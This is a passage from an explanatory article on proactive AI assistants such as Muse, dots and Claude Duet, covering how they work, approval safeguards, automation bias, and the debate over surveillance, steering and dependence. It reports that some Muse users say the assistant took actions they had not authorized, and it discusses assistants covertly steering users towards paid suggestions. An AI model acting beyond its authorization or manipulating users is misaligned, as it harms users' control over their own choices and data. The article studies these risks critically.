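# Proactive AI assistants that suggest actions from personal and work data: benefits, intrusion and dependence

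## What proactive assistants are and how they work

A proactive AI assistant offers help or begins a task without the user asking at that moment. It reads the email, calendars, messages and files that the user has connected to it, infers what the user probably needs, and proposes a next step. A reactive assistant may have access to the same data but uses them only when the user asks. Most people who have used a chatbot have used a reactive assistant. Proactive assistants became mainstream products in the autumn of 2026, when Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each launched one within about six weeks.

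Suppose a user receives forty messages on a Tuesday, and three of them matter. A client wants to move Thursday's call to three o'clock, when the user has a school concert on the calendar. The internet bill is $15 higher than last month's, and a colleague needs budget figures by Friday. A reactive assistant summarizes these messages only if the user asks something like "what do I have to deal with today?" A proactive assistant alerts the user by phone, without being asked, that the client's new time clashes with the concert, and drafts a reply offering Friday morning instead.

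The definition includes the words "at that moment" because the user has nearly always agreed to something earlier. A person who tells an assistant to look out for two-bedroom flats has chosen the topic but left the timing to the software. Google's Daily Brief, a morning digest, comes at a fixed time of day, but the software picks the contents. In the newest products, the software chooses both the topic and the timing, and most of the disagreement about proactive assistants is about this arrangement.

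### Earlier attempts

The idea of a proactive assistant is much older than the technology. Azhar's *Your agent, whose interests?* (2026) traces it to the computer scientist Pattie Maes, who wrote in 1994 of software that would act as a personal assistant and learn from its user, and to Nicholas Negroponte, founder of the MIT Media Lab, who called such software a digital butler. In the late 1990s, Microsoft's animated paperclip, Clippy, gave unrequested help a bad reputation. Google Now, which appeared on Android phones in 2012, had a narrower job. It showed cards with the travel time to work, or the details of a flight whose confirmation was in Gmail. Google's engineers had to plan each type of card in advance, so the product could not interpret a client's rambling note about Thursday. Large language models can, but for their first few years they waited for a prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing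 ChatGPT agent* (2025) gave "look at my calendar and brief me on upcoming client meetings" as a sample request, which the user still had to type. Isa Fulford, who worked on that product, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that users started every agent task, and that in future the agent should also do things nobody had asked for. Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT Pulse, which did research overnight and presented the results in the morning. It could also read Gmail and Google Calendar in the background if the user switched that on. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* announced shared agents for teams that keep working in the cloud while their users are away.

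### The working cycle

The products differ in detail, but the same eight steps describe all of them reasonably well.

The user first connects accounts, typically by signing in to a service such as mail. The service then issues the assistant a token, a digital key that can allow some functions and block others. An assistant can therefore have permission to read mail but not to send it, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says users can make that choice. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that permissions govern when ChatGPT may read from a connected account or act through it, but do not change what the account itself can reach. If an employee's login cannot open the payroll folder, ChatGPT cannot open it through that account either.

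Next the assistant watches for changes. It can check at set times, as a morning digest does, or react to events. To react to events, it relies on the mail or chat service to send it an automatic notice (a webhook) when a new message arrives, and the notice starts a task. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* covers these tasks, along with subscriptions that feed new messages from a chosen Slack channel into a conversation. OpenAI turns event-triggered tasks off by default in its healthcare product and tells customers not to use them for protected health information. Reacting to events makes a message at twenty to ten possible, but it also means the assistant reads more or less continuously.

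An assistant cannot tell from the client's email alone that this client hates early calls, or that the user has promised to attend the concert. It needs a memory of such facts, and the makers have moved from asking users to fill it towards filling it automatically. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, OpenAI began in June to roll out a background process that builds ChatGPT's memory from ordinary conversation and replaces the old list of saved memories. The score on OpenAI's test of factual recall rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 82.8% in 2026, which still leaves about one fact in six missing or wrong. ChatGPT can also form new memories while it works with a connected app, though some sensitive sources block this. Muse can act on a detail that its user mentioned once, and the user can tell it to "forget" particular things. Its memory also includes facts about other people.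 In one of Meta's examples, Muse remembers friends' dietary restrictions before it sends out dinner invitations.

The fourth step is deciding whether to say anything, which a reactive assistant never has to do. The software has to estimate how likely the user is to want help with this item now and how useful the help would be, then weigh that against how disruptive an interruption would be. Researchers have had a formal rule for this since the 1990s. Raising the threshold for making a suggestion reduces false alarms but makes the assistant miss more items that matter. Suppose three of Tuesday's forty messages matter. If the assistant flags ten messages, including all three that matter, the other seven are false alarms. If it flags only two, and both matter, it raises no false alarms but misses the third.

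Some engineers now give this decision to a separate component. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with software agents that carry out long tasks, where an early requirement can get buried under later information and stop affecting what the agent does. The paper adds a second agent that runs alongside the first, keeps a structured memory bank, and intervenes without waiting for a query. Reminding a person is harder than reminding another agent in at least one respect, because a person can get annoyed and switch the assistant off.

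Once the assistant has a reason to make a suggestion, it selects the relevant data. For the client's email, these would be the message itself, Thursday's and Friday's calendar entries and perhaps a remembered preference. It should leave out the letter from the clinic in the same inbox. Users can't easily see mistakes at this step, so it helps that each item in Google's Daily Brief has a "More" button that shows where the item came from. Data can also leave the assistant through web searches. When ChatGPT searches the web during a task, it may use information from the conversation to shape the search, although some connected sources restrict this.

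A language model then writes the suggestion, which may be one line or a finished document. The wording already reflects a choice about what to propose. For example, "Offer Friday at ten?" and "Skip the concert?" resolve the same scheduling conflict in different ways.

Proactive assistants usually show an approval prompt before taking an action that would affect the outside world. ChatGPT pauses the task until the user has reviewed the action. Muse adds a separate agent called the Sentinel, which runs on the same virtual machine but apart from Muse. The Sentinel must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet, and it prompts the user when it needs to. Anthropic's Claude Duet similarly passes actions through a classifier, a model trained to catch steps that the user did not ask for. In these designs, software does much of the checking and helps determine when a human gets to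 check.

Finally, the assistant learns from the user's response. Android Central's *Google's new Gemini features will take all the annoying busywork* (2026) mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on the Daily Brief, and OpenAI has a fifteen-minute tutorial on giving context to a dot (its name for the assistant) and correcting its work. Such explicit feedback is much easier to interpret than silence, because a user who reads a reminder, finds it useful and deals with the matter by phone leaves the same trace as one who never looked at it.

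### Four levels of initiative

Proactive behaviour ranges from showing a discreet notice to sending an email. It can be divided into four levels, applied here to the client's message.

| Level | What happens on Tuesday morning | What is left for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | A notice: the client wants to move Thursday's call to three | Spot the clash, choose a new time, write, send |
| Suggesting | A proposal: three o'clock clashes with the concert, so offer Friday at ten | Agree or not, write, send |
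| Preparing a draft | A finished reply offering Friday at ten, unsent | Read it, correct it, send |
| Acting | The reply goes out and the calendar changes | Check afterwards, and undo what can still be undone |

Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, describes a full version of the fourth level, in which the agent receives a coworker's message, works out what the user might want to say, and sends a reply. For anything sensitive, current products mostly stop just short of this. They prepare a draft and ask the user to approve it before the last step. How much protection this gives depends on whether the user reads the draft.

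A single piece of help can involve several levels. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the assistant notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and checks the shop's price-match policy without asking. It starts a refund request only after the user approves.

The levels describe what an assistant does, but they are a poor guide to how much data it reads. An assistant has to read all forty messages to report that three of them matter. One that only informs the user can therefore need as much access as one that acts, so choosing a cautious setting limits the damage from a bad action but may not improve privacy.

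### The products at the end of 2026

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes it as more proactive and longer-running than typical chatbots. People talk to it in its own app or in WhatsApp. It reads the apps the user connects, at the level of access the user sets, and can also draw on material from Meta's own services. For example, it can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. It makes unprompted suggestions based on what it remembers, and it keeps working after the user closes the app, returning when something changes or when it needs a decision. Meta's usual examples of actions that need the user's approval are sending an email and making a purchase. The user can inspect a log of everything Muse has done and plans to do. At launch it was open to adults in the United States and free for most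 uses, with paid plans for heavier use. It soon became the top free iPhone app in the country, as Azhar noted. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026), dated 7 December, announced its launch in the European Union.

OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, which *Introducing dots* calls "always-on agents built to handle everything". A dot works across the apps its user has connected to ChatGPT. OpenAI's examples of unprompted help include spotting an unexpected rise in an internet bill and a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event. Under ChatGPT's general rules for connected apps, permissions decide what a dot may read, and a task that needs approval stops until it is approved. At first only subscribers to the expensive Pro plan could use dots. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed this to the computing power they need, and told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that a limited release would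 also help the company learn how people use them. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide at no extra charge, and widened access across its plans to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. The two Business plans also include dots, and on ChatGPT Enterprise they are on by default. Plus users in the United States also gained Wallet, which completes purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval.

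*Introducing Claude Duet* (Anthropic, 21 October 2026) announced the narrowest release of the three, a research preview with a waitlist, starting with Pro and Max subscribers in the United States and aimed at professionals and small-business owners. Duet sends a short brief each morning on the most important items across the user's connected apps. It then monitors those apps and is supposed to send a message only when something needs the user's attention. Anthropic promises that Duet checks with the user before acting on their behalf, and adds that Duet's own judgment determines "what needs you, what can wait, and when to check with you first". A further classifier examines each message for leaks of sensitive information, a risk specific to an assistant that reads private mail and also writes to other people.

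Google gave its assistant access to email earlier, but that assistant takes less initiative. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Can Proactively Analyze Gmail, Photos, Searches* (2026) reported the January 2026 introduction of Personal Intelligence, a setting that lets Gemini draw on Gmail, Search, Photos and YouTube. Google added the Daily Brief later that year, at its I/O conference. Gemini prepares the brief each morning from Gmail, Google Calendar, other connected apps and past Gemini chats, and users cannot choose the hour. The brief informs and suggests, so users have little to approve. To get it, they must switch on Personal Intelligence, Memory and the link to Google's office apps. It was first available to paying adults in the United States, and by September Google was gradually opening it to free accounts there, according to Android Central's *Gemini's Daily Brief drops its subscription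 fee*. The Next Web's *Gemini gets a morning routine, a new look, and an AI agent* also described Spark, a cloud-based agent from the same event that handles work continuing around the clock. In April, Android Authority's *Here's your first look at Google's upcoming 'Proactive Assistance' feature for Gemini* (2026) described a different design, which Google was still developing. It would base suggestions on notifications, selected apps and whatever is on the phone's screen, and do all the processing on the phone.

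Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, reads the mail, files and meetings that an employee already has the right to open. In 2025 it gained scheduled prompts, which let a worker request, for example, a summary of unread mail every morning. By the definition above, these are near the reactive end, because the worker chooses both the topic and the time. Employers as well as workers decide what to approve, since company administrators control which Copilot features staff get. Microsoft also sells Agent 365, a system for managing a company's AI agents. OpenAI is bringing its "specialist dots" for organisations to Agent 365, so some Microsoft customers' first proactive assistant may come from OpenAI.

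### Automation bias

All of these products depend on a person to judge their suggestions. Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output too much weight and contrary information too little. The term comes from research on pilots and cockpit automation, and it covers two kinds of error.

A commission error is acting on a wrong suggestion. For example, an assistant proposes Friday at ten for a client call, and the user presses "send" even though their calendar, open in the next window, shows a flight at half past nine. This counts as automation bias because the user gave too little weight to correct information that was available. If the flight had not appeared anywhere, the decision would have been unlucky, and more vigilance would not have helped.

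An omission error occurs when the user misses something because the assistant did not flag it. On the same Tuesday, the morning brief lists the client's call and the internet bill but leaves out a colleague's request for budget figures by Friday. Before having an assistant, the user skimmed the whole inbox and would have seen the request. Now the user closes the brief because it looks complete, and the colleague still doesn't have the figures on Friday afternoon.

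Approval prompts, the safeguard that the makers stress most, give users a chance to catch bad suggestions but don't help with missed ones. When the assistant wrongly stays silent, no prompt appears, and users find out only by going through the inbox themselves, which is the job they had hoped to hand over.

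## The case for assistants that speak first

The case for proactive assistants starts with problems people already had, such as overlooking messages and overpaying for things. Its supporters are mostly the companies that sell these assistants and some of the people who write about them. They make several separate arguments, so a reader can accept one without accepting the others.

### Things people don't know they have missed

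Nobody can ask for help with something they have forgotten or never noticed. A user who hasn't seen that the internet bill has gone up by $15 a month has no reason to tell a reactive assistant to look for a better deal, and goes on paying the extra. This is what OpenAI means when it promises that dots "find ways to help before you ask". Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, repeats an example from the launch, in which an early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication. The tester's dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it after getting approval.

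Noah Shinn, the founder of Instinct, gives a more urgent example. The start-up's assistant has no app of its own and contacts users by text message, phone call and email. Investors valued the company at $10 billion in September 2026, when the assistant was still invitation-only. In 虎嗅网's *对话Instinct创始人* (2026), a Chinese translation of an interview with Patrick O'Shaughnessy, Shinn describes Instinct phoning a user five minutes before a three o'clock deadline to sign a contract. The document is in the user's inbox, and Instinct offers to send an email that will bring it back to the top.

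An assistant can help with a forgotten matter only if the matter left some trace in the connected data and the software recognizes its importance while there is still time to act. Unlike a commission agreed by email, a promise made over lunch usually leaves no such trace.

The case for an assistant that speaks first is strongest for matters that come up and expire between the times when a person would normally check. A user could ask a reactive assistant "what have I missed?" every morning, and for the internet bill this would work nearly as well, since a day's delay does almost no harm. It would not help with the contract if the reminder arrived at noon and the user did not ask again before three.

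Lance Ulanoff, in TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, recounts how Muse found an important message he had missed, drafted a reply for the two of them to edit, and sent it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK today* describes a similar surprise that Graham Barlow had with a dot. These accounts show that the software can catch real oversights, but not how often it does, since users may not know about important messages that the software also missed.

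### Not knowing what to ask for

An assistant that can do almost anything gives new users little idea of where to begin. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, calls this the "blank page" problem. Siegler is a technology writer and investor, so it seems fair to allow for some enthusiasm. In Siegler's account, people often arrive with one idea, perhaps something a friend has tried, and after trying it they have seen little more than a demo. The enormous range of possible requests makes this worse, because it may overwhelm people so much that they ask for nothing.

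An assistant that speaks first gets around this by showing users what it can do with their own bills and appointments, and it keeps doing so after the novelty has gone. Siegler credits Instinct with recognizing this early, since it messaged people from the start about what it could do for them. If this argument is right, proactive help should spread the benefits of AI beyond the minority who enjoy working out what to type. Siegler also warns that users will switch off an assistant that makes too many suggestions, or whose suggestions reveal an uncomfortable amount of knowledge about them, though Muse and dots avoided both problems in Siegler's early testing.

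An unusually large experiment provides some evidence that access to a capable tool isn't enough. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft and 66 large firms gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to a randomly chosen half of 7,137 office workers, while the other half kept their existing tools. The firms agreed to keep the two groups separate for six months, and workers with Copilot could choose whether to use it.

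Many workers with access to Copilot ignored it. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, found that the average worker with access used it in 41% of the weeks, and one in ten never used it. The share of workers using it each week peaked at 55% when they first got access and settled at about 37% in the last two months. The firms studied had wanted to be early adopters, so take-up elsewhere might well have been lower.

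Use varied widely by employer, from an average of 6.3% of weeks per worker at the firm with the lowest use to 75% at the firm with the highest. A worker's firm explained about 26% of the variation in use, while their earlier habits with email, meetings and documents explained 12%. Dillon and colleagues suggest that training or management may account for the differences between firms, but they had no data on either.

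This could be because people don't know what to ask for, or because the Copilot of 2023 wasn't much use in some jobs. And if the firms differed because of training, good training might teach people what to ask for without any need for unrequested suggestions.

### Time and attention spent on sorting

Keeping up with an inbox takes many people hours, because finding the three messages that matter among forty means at least glancing at all of them. Before the experiment, the workers in Dillon and colleagues' sample spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email, more than a quarter of a typical working week. For most of them, email was something they had to get through in order to do their actual jobs.

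Supporters want software to check people's information for them, as in the morning brief from Anthropic's Claude Duet. Siegler expects email to turn into a to-do list that an assistant curates, and argues that saving even five minutes per task soon adds up. Siegler also puts off tedious jobs, sometimes until it is too late, and so sees some of the benefit as getting them done at all. Shinn's favourite example is arranging a meeting, which can take several rounds of email when one person is travelling and the other is in a different time zone. If both use Instinct, their assistants can settle on a time. *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch statement, makes a larger promise, suggesting that people will be able to take on ambitious projects for which they previously lacked the time or support.

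On this argument the supporters have their best numbers, again from the Copilot experiment. The table shows average hours per week.

| Activity | Before the experiment | Change among everyone offered Copilot | Estimated change among regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
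| Video meetings | 5.2 | No significant change | No significant change |

The 1.3 hours saved is about 15 minutes per working day. This is the more reliable of the two email figures because it comes directly from comparing the two randomly chosen groups, including people who were offered Copilot but never opened it. Regular users answered about as many email conversations as before, so they don't seem to have saved time by leaving emails unanswered.

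The saving of 3.6 hours is an estimate for regular users, whom Dillon and colleagues defined as those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. They couldn't simply compare these workers with everyone else, because people who take to a new tool may also get through email quickly. Instead, they divided the average saving across everyone offered Copilot by the share of workers the offer had turned into regular users. The ratio of the average saving to 3.6 hours implies that this share was a little over a third. The method attributes the whole saving to those regular users, so if occasional users also saved time, the true figure for regular users is lower than 3.6 hours.

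A companion report on the experiment, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), gives a much smaller number. It covers over 6,000 workers at 56 firms, and finds that those who used Copilot at least once a week spent half an hour less per week reading email, a fall of 18%. That implies a starting point of just under three hours a week, whereas the larger paper starts from nearly twelve, so the two analyses must have measured email time differently. The larger paper counts sessions, which start when someone opens an email and continue until fifteen minutes pass without another one, so they probably include some time spent on other things. Both analyses find a saving, but the number of hours depends heavily on how email time is defined.

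The results for other kinds of work were more mixed. Among regular users, documents with several contributors were finished about three days sooner, from a baseline of twelve days, while documents with a single author took as long as before. Time spent in meetings didn't fall, even though workers used Copilot there more than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues attribute this to the fact that people can change how they handle their own inbox without consulting anyone, but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. By the same logic, Shinn's automatic scheduling should take longer to show benefits than a good morning brief, since it requires the other person to have an assistant too.

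The main weakness of this evidence as support for proactive help is that the Copilot in the experiment generally waited for a request. It could flag emails that needed an answer or draft replies, but only after the worker turned to it. A proactive assistant might save more time because workers wouldn't have to ask, or less because it would interrupt them, sometimes with false alarms. Only studies of unrequested suggestions can settle which is true.

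The experiment also did not measure productivity. The researchers could see how long people spent in each program, but not what they wrote or how good it was. Workers produced about as many documents as before, so it is unclear where the saved time went. Dillon and colleagues cite research in Denmark by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found that chatbots at work had no measurable effect on earnings or hours. Three of the study's four authors worked at Microsoft, whose marketing team had recruited the firms. This could introduce some bias, although random assignment protects the main comparison from most of it.

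### People who find the paperwork hard

A reactive assistant requires abilities that its user may lack. People have to remember a hospital appointment before they can ask about it. Someone reading a letter from the tax office in a second language may not realize that it matters, and so may not ask what it means. People who feel overwhelmed by forms may stop opening them. With a proactive assistant, these users only have to understand the suggestion and decide whether to act on it.

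The stakes also vary by user. An assistant saves a few minutes for a well-organized professional who would have spotted the clash with the school concert anyway, but it may prevent months of lost income for someone who might miss the deadline for renewing a benefit. If proactive assistants mostly prevent omissions, they should do the most good for people who would otherwise miss the most deadlines and conflicts.

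This may be the most attractive argument of the five, and it has the thinnest evidence. *Meta's Muse AI Is Winning Over Older Adults. Privacy Experts Are Worried* (Chow, 2026) reports that older Americans are taking up Muse for everyday tasks and companionship, which is evidence that young enthusiasts aren't the only people who want such a product. But most older people don't have serious trouble with memory or paperwork, and enjoying Muse's company is a different benefit from getting a form in on time. The Copilot experiment adds little evidence here because its participants were all office workers at large firms who already used Microsoft's programs heavily. The people who would gain most from an assistant's suggestions may also be the least able to recognize bad ones.

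Price could also keep them from benefiting, though Muse is mostly free. Shinn expects always-on assistants to need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as chatbots that only answer questions, because they check mail and transactions around the clock. Instinct has built its own system for running models cheaply so that it can offer the service free. OpenAI told Ortiz that efficiency gains allowed it to offer dots on the Plus plan.

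### Silence leaves someone else's default in place

Supporters argue that an assistant that says nothing is less neutral than critics sometimes assume, because it leaves in place an arrangement that somebody chose for their own reasons. For example, a subscription renews itself because the seller set it up that way. An assistant that can see nobody has used the service for months, and says nothing, in effect helps the seller.

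Shinn says some users let Instinct go through their bank transactions, and many discover subscriptions they had forgotten. Instinct asks whether they want to keep paying. If they don't, it logs in to the company's website, fetches the security code from the user's email and cancels the subscription. In Shinn's example, this saves $2,000 in one month. O'Shaughnessy remarked that any product that makes its money from customers' inertia may be finished.

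The argument also assumes that the assistant will serve the user better than the existing default does. Shinn thinks an agent that was cleverer than its user and worked for advertisers would be dangerously persuasive, so Instinct refuses advertising. It plans instead to charge businesses a commission on purchases, much as American Express does. This is probably an improvement, but it still leaves a conflict of interest, because Instinct would earn a commission when a user books a flight and nothing when a user cancels a subscription. Travel accounts for about half of the spending that goes through Instinct.

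Other makers also have commercial ties. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, and Barlow lists the price-comparison site MoneySuperMarket and the retailers Tesco and John Lewis among OpenAI's partners for the British launch of dots. So a user who accepts that silence has drawbacks still has to ask whose default each assistant would put in place of the old one.

### What the uptake figures show

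Supporters can also point out that people want these products. Muse took only ten days to reach the top of the US iPhone chart (Hall, 2026, *Meta's new Muse AI agent app overtakes ChatGPT as top iPhone app*), and it was still first in late October, according to Siegler. The research firm Sensor Tower estimates that Americans downloaded it 10.2 million times in its first 40 days (EconoTimes, 2026, *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads*). Only eleven apps had reached 10 million downloads as fast (Mendes, 2026, *Meta’s Muse app tops 10 million US downloads in 40 days*). Most of those were games, and the most recent was Threads, also from Meta, in 2023.

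The Japanese site 男子ハック's *MetaのAIアプリ「Muse」、米国1000万ダウンロードを40日で突破* (2026) compares Muse's 10 million US downloads in 40 days with Sensor Tower's figures for rival apps. In their first 40 days in the United States, ChatGPT had 3.7 million downloads, Grok 500,000 and Claude 200,000. The comparison somewhat favors Muse, because people had been using ChatGPT on the web for months before its app appeared. Meta also advertised Muse heavily. The app accounted for an estimated 23% of Meta's US advertising spending in September and 39% in the first part of October.

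Retention is more informative than downloads, because advertising can get people to install an app but can do little to keep them using it. After seven days Muse had kept 30% of its American users, against an average of 19% for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. After fourteen days the figures were 23% and 16%, so Muse's lead had shrunk from eleven percentage points to seven, and more than three quarters of the people who tried it had stopped using it.

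Shinn reports that Instinct keeps about 80% of users long-term once they have linked at least one sensitive account, such as a bank card, and found the service valuable. Users typically take two or three weeks to reach this point. The doubtful ones have presumably left by then, so the figure reflects satisfied users more than typical ones.

These numbers don't measure whether users are better off, and they don't separate proactive help from other uses. Muse also answers requests, so someone who keeps it only to turn recipe videos into shopping lists counts the same as someone it has saved from missing a deadline.

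## The case against an assistant that watches and suggests

Critics of proactive assistants object to what the software has to read, to the companies that shape its suggestions, and to what may happen to people who rely on it for years. Few deny that it can be useful, for instance by catching a forgotten invoice. Their criticism contains four separate arguments, and refuting one would not refute the others. For example, a company might solve the privacy problem by processing everything on the user's phone and still steer users towards its business partners.

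Each argument combines a factual premise, which researchers can test, with a moral premise, which no experiment can settle.

| Argument | Factual premise | Moral premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | To anticipate needs, an assistant must read nearly everything, nearly all the time | Constant reading of people's private lives wrongs them, even if nothing leaks | Intrusion is part of the product |
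| Steering | Whoever picks the suggestions changes what people choose, and can adjust the influence to each person | People should be able to see and weigh what influences their decisions | Pressing "approve" doesn't make a decision fully the user's own |
| Dependence | People who stop noticing and planning get worse at both, and find it hard to leave | These abilities are worth keeping, even when software does the job well | A helpful assistant can leave its user worse off |
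| Domination | The maker can change what the assistant reads and suggests, and users can do little about it | Nobody should have such power over other people's choices, however kindly they use it | A well-behaved maker doesn't solve the problem |

### Surveillance

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, has made this argument for years, often by taking an appealing task and listing the access it requires. In a clip on Dailymotion from a January 2026 interview at Davos, she said that to organize a birthday party, an agent needs the user's calendar, a credit card to book the restaurant, the browser and search history, and Signal to message the guests. The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’* reports her answer to Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who had predicted that Copilot would do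 people's Christmas shopping by following the family group chat. The access she listed for that job included her home address and the ability to message her siblings on her behalf. She called the result "a kind of a backdoor" into Signal.

In both examples, somebody has asked for something. A proactive assistant needs even more access, because nobody has told it where to look. An assistant asked to plan a party could read only one week of the calendar. A proactive assistant must already be reading the user's data to notice that a birthday is coming up and nobody has booked a table.

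In *AI Agent, AI Spy*, a talk at a hackers' congress in December 2025, Tiwari and Whittaker argued that the need for so much data is inherent in the technology. In the transcript, Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup*, Whittaker says that what the industry calls "context" means as much of a person's data as possible, all the time. Users of some systems can restrict access, but that makes the agent less capable. She sees a similar conflict between autonomy and consent. Booking a trip from Paris to Berlin could take an agent hundreds of requests to other software, and few users would put up with approving each one, so they give broad permission at the start. Whittaker compares this to letting in five men to fix the plumbing and agreeing that they can have a copy of the keys, let in anyone they want and go through all your things.

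The problem is especially serious for Signal, because encryption can't hide a message from software that reads the recipient's screen. Klosowski (2026) reports in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* that Google and Apple have both released features in the past year that can do this. In November 2026 Signal announced that it would block them by default. Whittaker (2026) admits in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* that the block is incomplete. She also notes that a captured chat exposes everyone in it, including people who have never used an assistant. She is also worried about Meta's Muse, because it can reach other apps through the deep permissions that users grant during setup. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users — but not in a good way* adds that Meta trains its models on interactions with Muse by default, and that some early users say Muse did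 things they hadn't authorized.

Whittaker herself sometimes stops short of calling intrusion unavoidable. At Davos she said, "There are ways to do it better". In a conversation with Kenneth Cukier of *The Economist*, covered in Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025), she asked for a way for apps to opt out of agents' access. That request would make little sense if an assistant needed access to every app to be useful. *Proactive Computing* (2026) recommends that proactive systems run only when they are likely to provide value, instead of all the time. Apple also markets Private Cloud Compute as a private way to run AI models on personal data, although *Apple’s Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026) describes some tension between protecting such data and making full use of it.

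So only a weaker version of the factual premise is true. Some software has to read the messages, but the maker doesn't have to let its staff read them or train future models on them.

Supporters can challenge the moral premise by pointing to human secretaries. A good secretary opens the boss's mail, remembers that a client hates early calls and mentions the school concert without being asked. Hardly anyone would say the boss is under surveillance. Because a secretary can gossip, some people might rather have software read a letter from their clinic.

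The comparison with a secretary is a good reply to anyone who thinks constant reading is wrong in itself, but it is a weaker defence of the actual products. An executive hires the secretary and can insist on loyalty, whereas an assistant's maker may also earn money from advertisers or shops. A fully connected assistant may also see bank transactions and family chats, while a secretary mostly sees business letters. People who write to an executive expect a secretary to open the letter, but a friend writing on Signal doesn't expect an assistant to read the message. The comparison would hold for an assistant that served only its user, didn't share what it learned and didn't read what other people had told the user in confidence.

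### Steering

The legal scholar Karen Yeung made this argument years before chatbots became popular. *‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2017) starts from the nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that shifts behaviour without removing any option. A cafeteria can nudge customers by putting the fruit in front of the chocolate cake. Every customer sees the same display, and it doesn't change if they ignore it.

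Yeung calls a software nudge that keeps adjusting a "hypernudge". She contrasts a speed hump, which slows ambulances along with everyone else, with Google Maps, which works out a new route whenever the driver ignores its directions. A hypernudge responds to the individual's behaviour and to trends across all users, and it sends data back to the designer, who can use them for other purposes.

One of Yeung's main examples is Facebook's News Feed. According to a figure she cites, the average user had access to about 1,500 posts a day but looked at only 300, so the ranking largely decided what people saw. A proactive assistant narrows the selection much further, for example from forty messages to three, and then proposes what to do about each. If the user turns down a call on Friday at ten, the assistant may learn to offer afternoons. It could learn in the same way that this user agrees to almost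 anything late at night.

Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn made a commercial version of this argument in 2024. In their "intention economy", as the University of Cambridge describes it, AI assistants forecast what people will soon want, and companies bid to supply it before those people have decided. In one example, an assistant reminds the user that they mentioned feeling overworked and offers to book a cinema ticket discussed earlier. The offer sounds considerate, but the user can't tell whether the cinema paid for it. Chaudhary and Penn call this economy an aspiration of the industry, and Penn adds that the developments behind it are not necessarily bad.

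*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. Persuasion gives people reasons to consider and coercion takes away their acceptable options, but people usually know when either is happening. When they discover that they have been manipulated, they feel "played". By this definition, the cinema suggestion is manipulative if it is designed to exploit the user's tiredness and to conceal this from them. A notice that the internet bill has gone up by $15 is not manipulative, provided the user can see both bills.

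The usual reply is that every interface steers people. An inbox with the newest message at the top, for example, favours whoever wrote last. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudges, argued that people who design choices can't avoid influencing what others choose, so they might as well do it for good. Susser and colleagues accept part of this. They don't object to nutrition labels, which influence people openly and help them think. They find the cafeteria display "plausibly manipulative", but allow that its benefits might justify it. This limits the steering argument to hidden influence that exploits a weakness. The usual reply doesn't defeat that narrower argument, because the need to put an inbox in some order doesn't justify a company secretly selling places in it.

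*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that having the final choice about whether to use something an AI has produced doesn't by itself give a person control over the resulting action. Someone deciding whether to send or delete a finished draft has a real choice, but may never think of the answer they would have written themselves. This limits how far supporters can defend these assistants by saying that the user still decides.

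Yeung doubts that consent at sign-up helps much either. She cites an estimate that reading all the privacy policies a person accepts would take 244 hours a year. Someone who did read them would still be agreeing to future uses that the company may not have thought of yet. She adds that consent to data processing doesn't give a company permission to deceive people.

In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply to Susser and colleagues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so the claim that online manipulation reduces autonomy needs evidence. That seems right, but a feeling of control isn't enough evidence either way. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), a study of content feeds, people whose AI started the conversation felt about as much in control as people who had to start it themselves. The AI waited until they had scrolled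 past about twenty items, and changed nothing until they clicked. Two participants in an earlier stage compared a more proactive version to "someone looking over my shoulder". These results are encouraging about annoyance, but they can't rule out steering, because people who are influenced without noticing would still feel in control. A better test is to compare what people choose with and without the suggestions, as experiments on persuasion do.

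### Dependence

In TechRadar's *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says*, Whittaker mocks the promise that an agent will do everything while "your brain can sit in a jar". According to The Next Web, she told Bloomberg that she occasionally uses AI to format documents but doesn't ask it questions, because she doesn't want its answer to cut short her own thinking about an idea.

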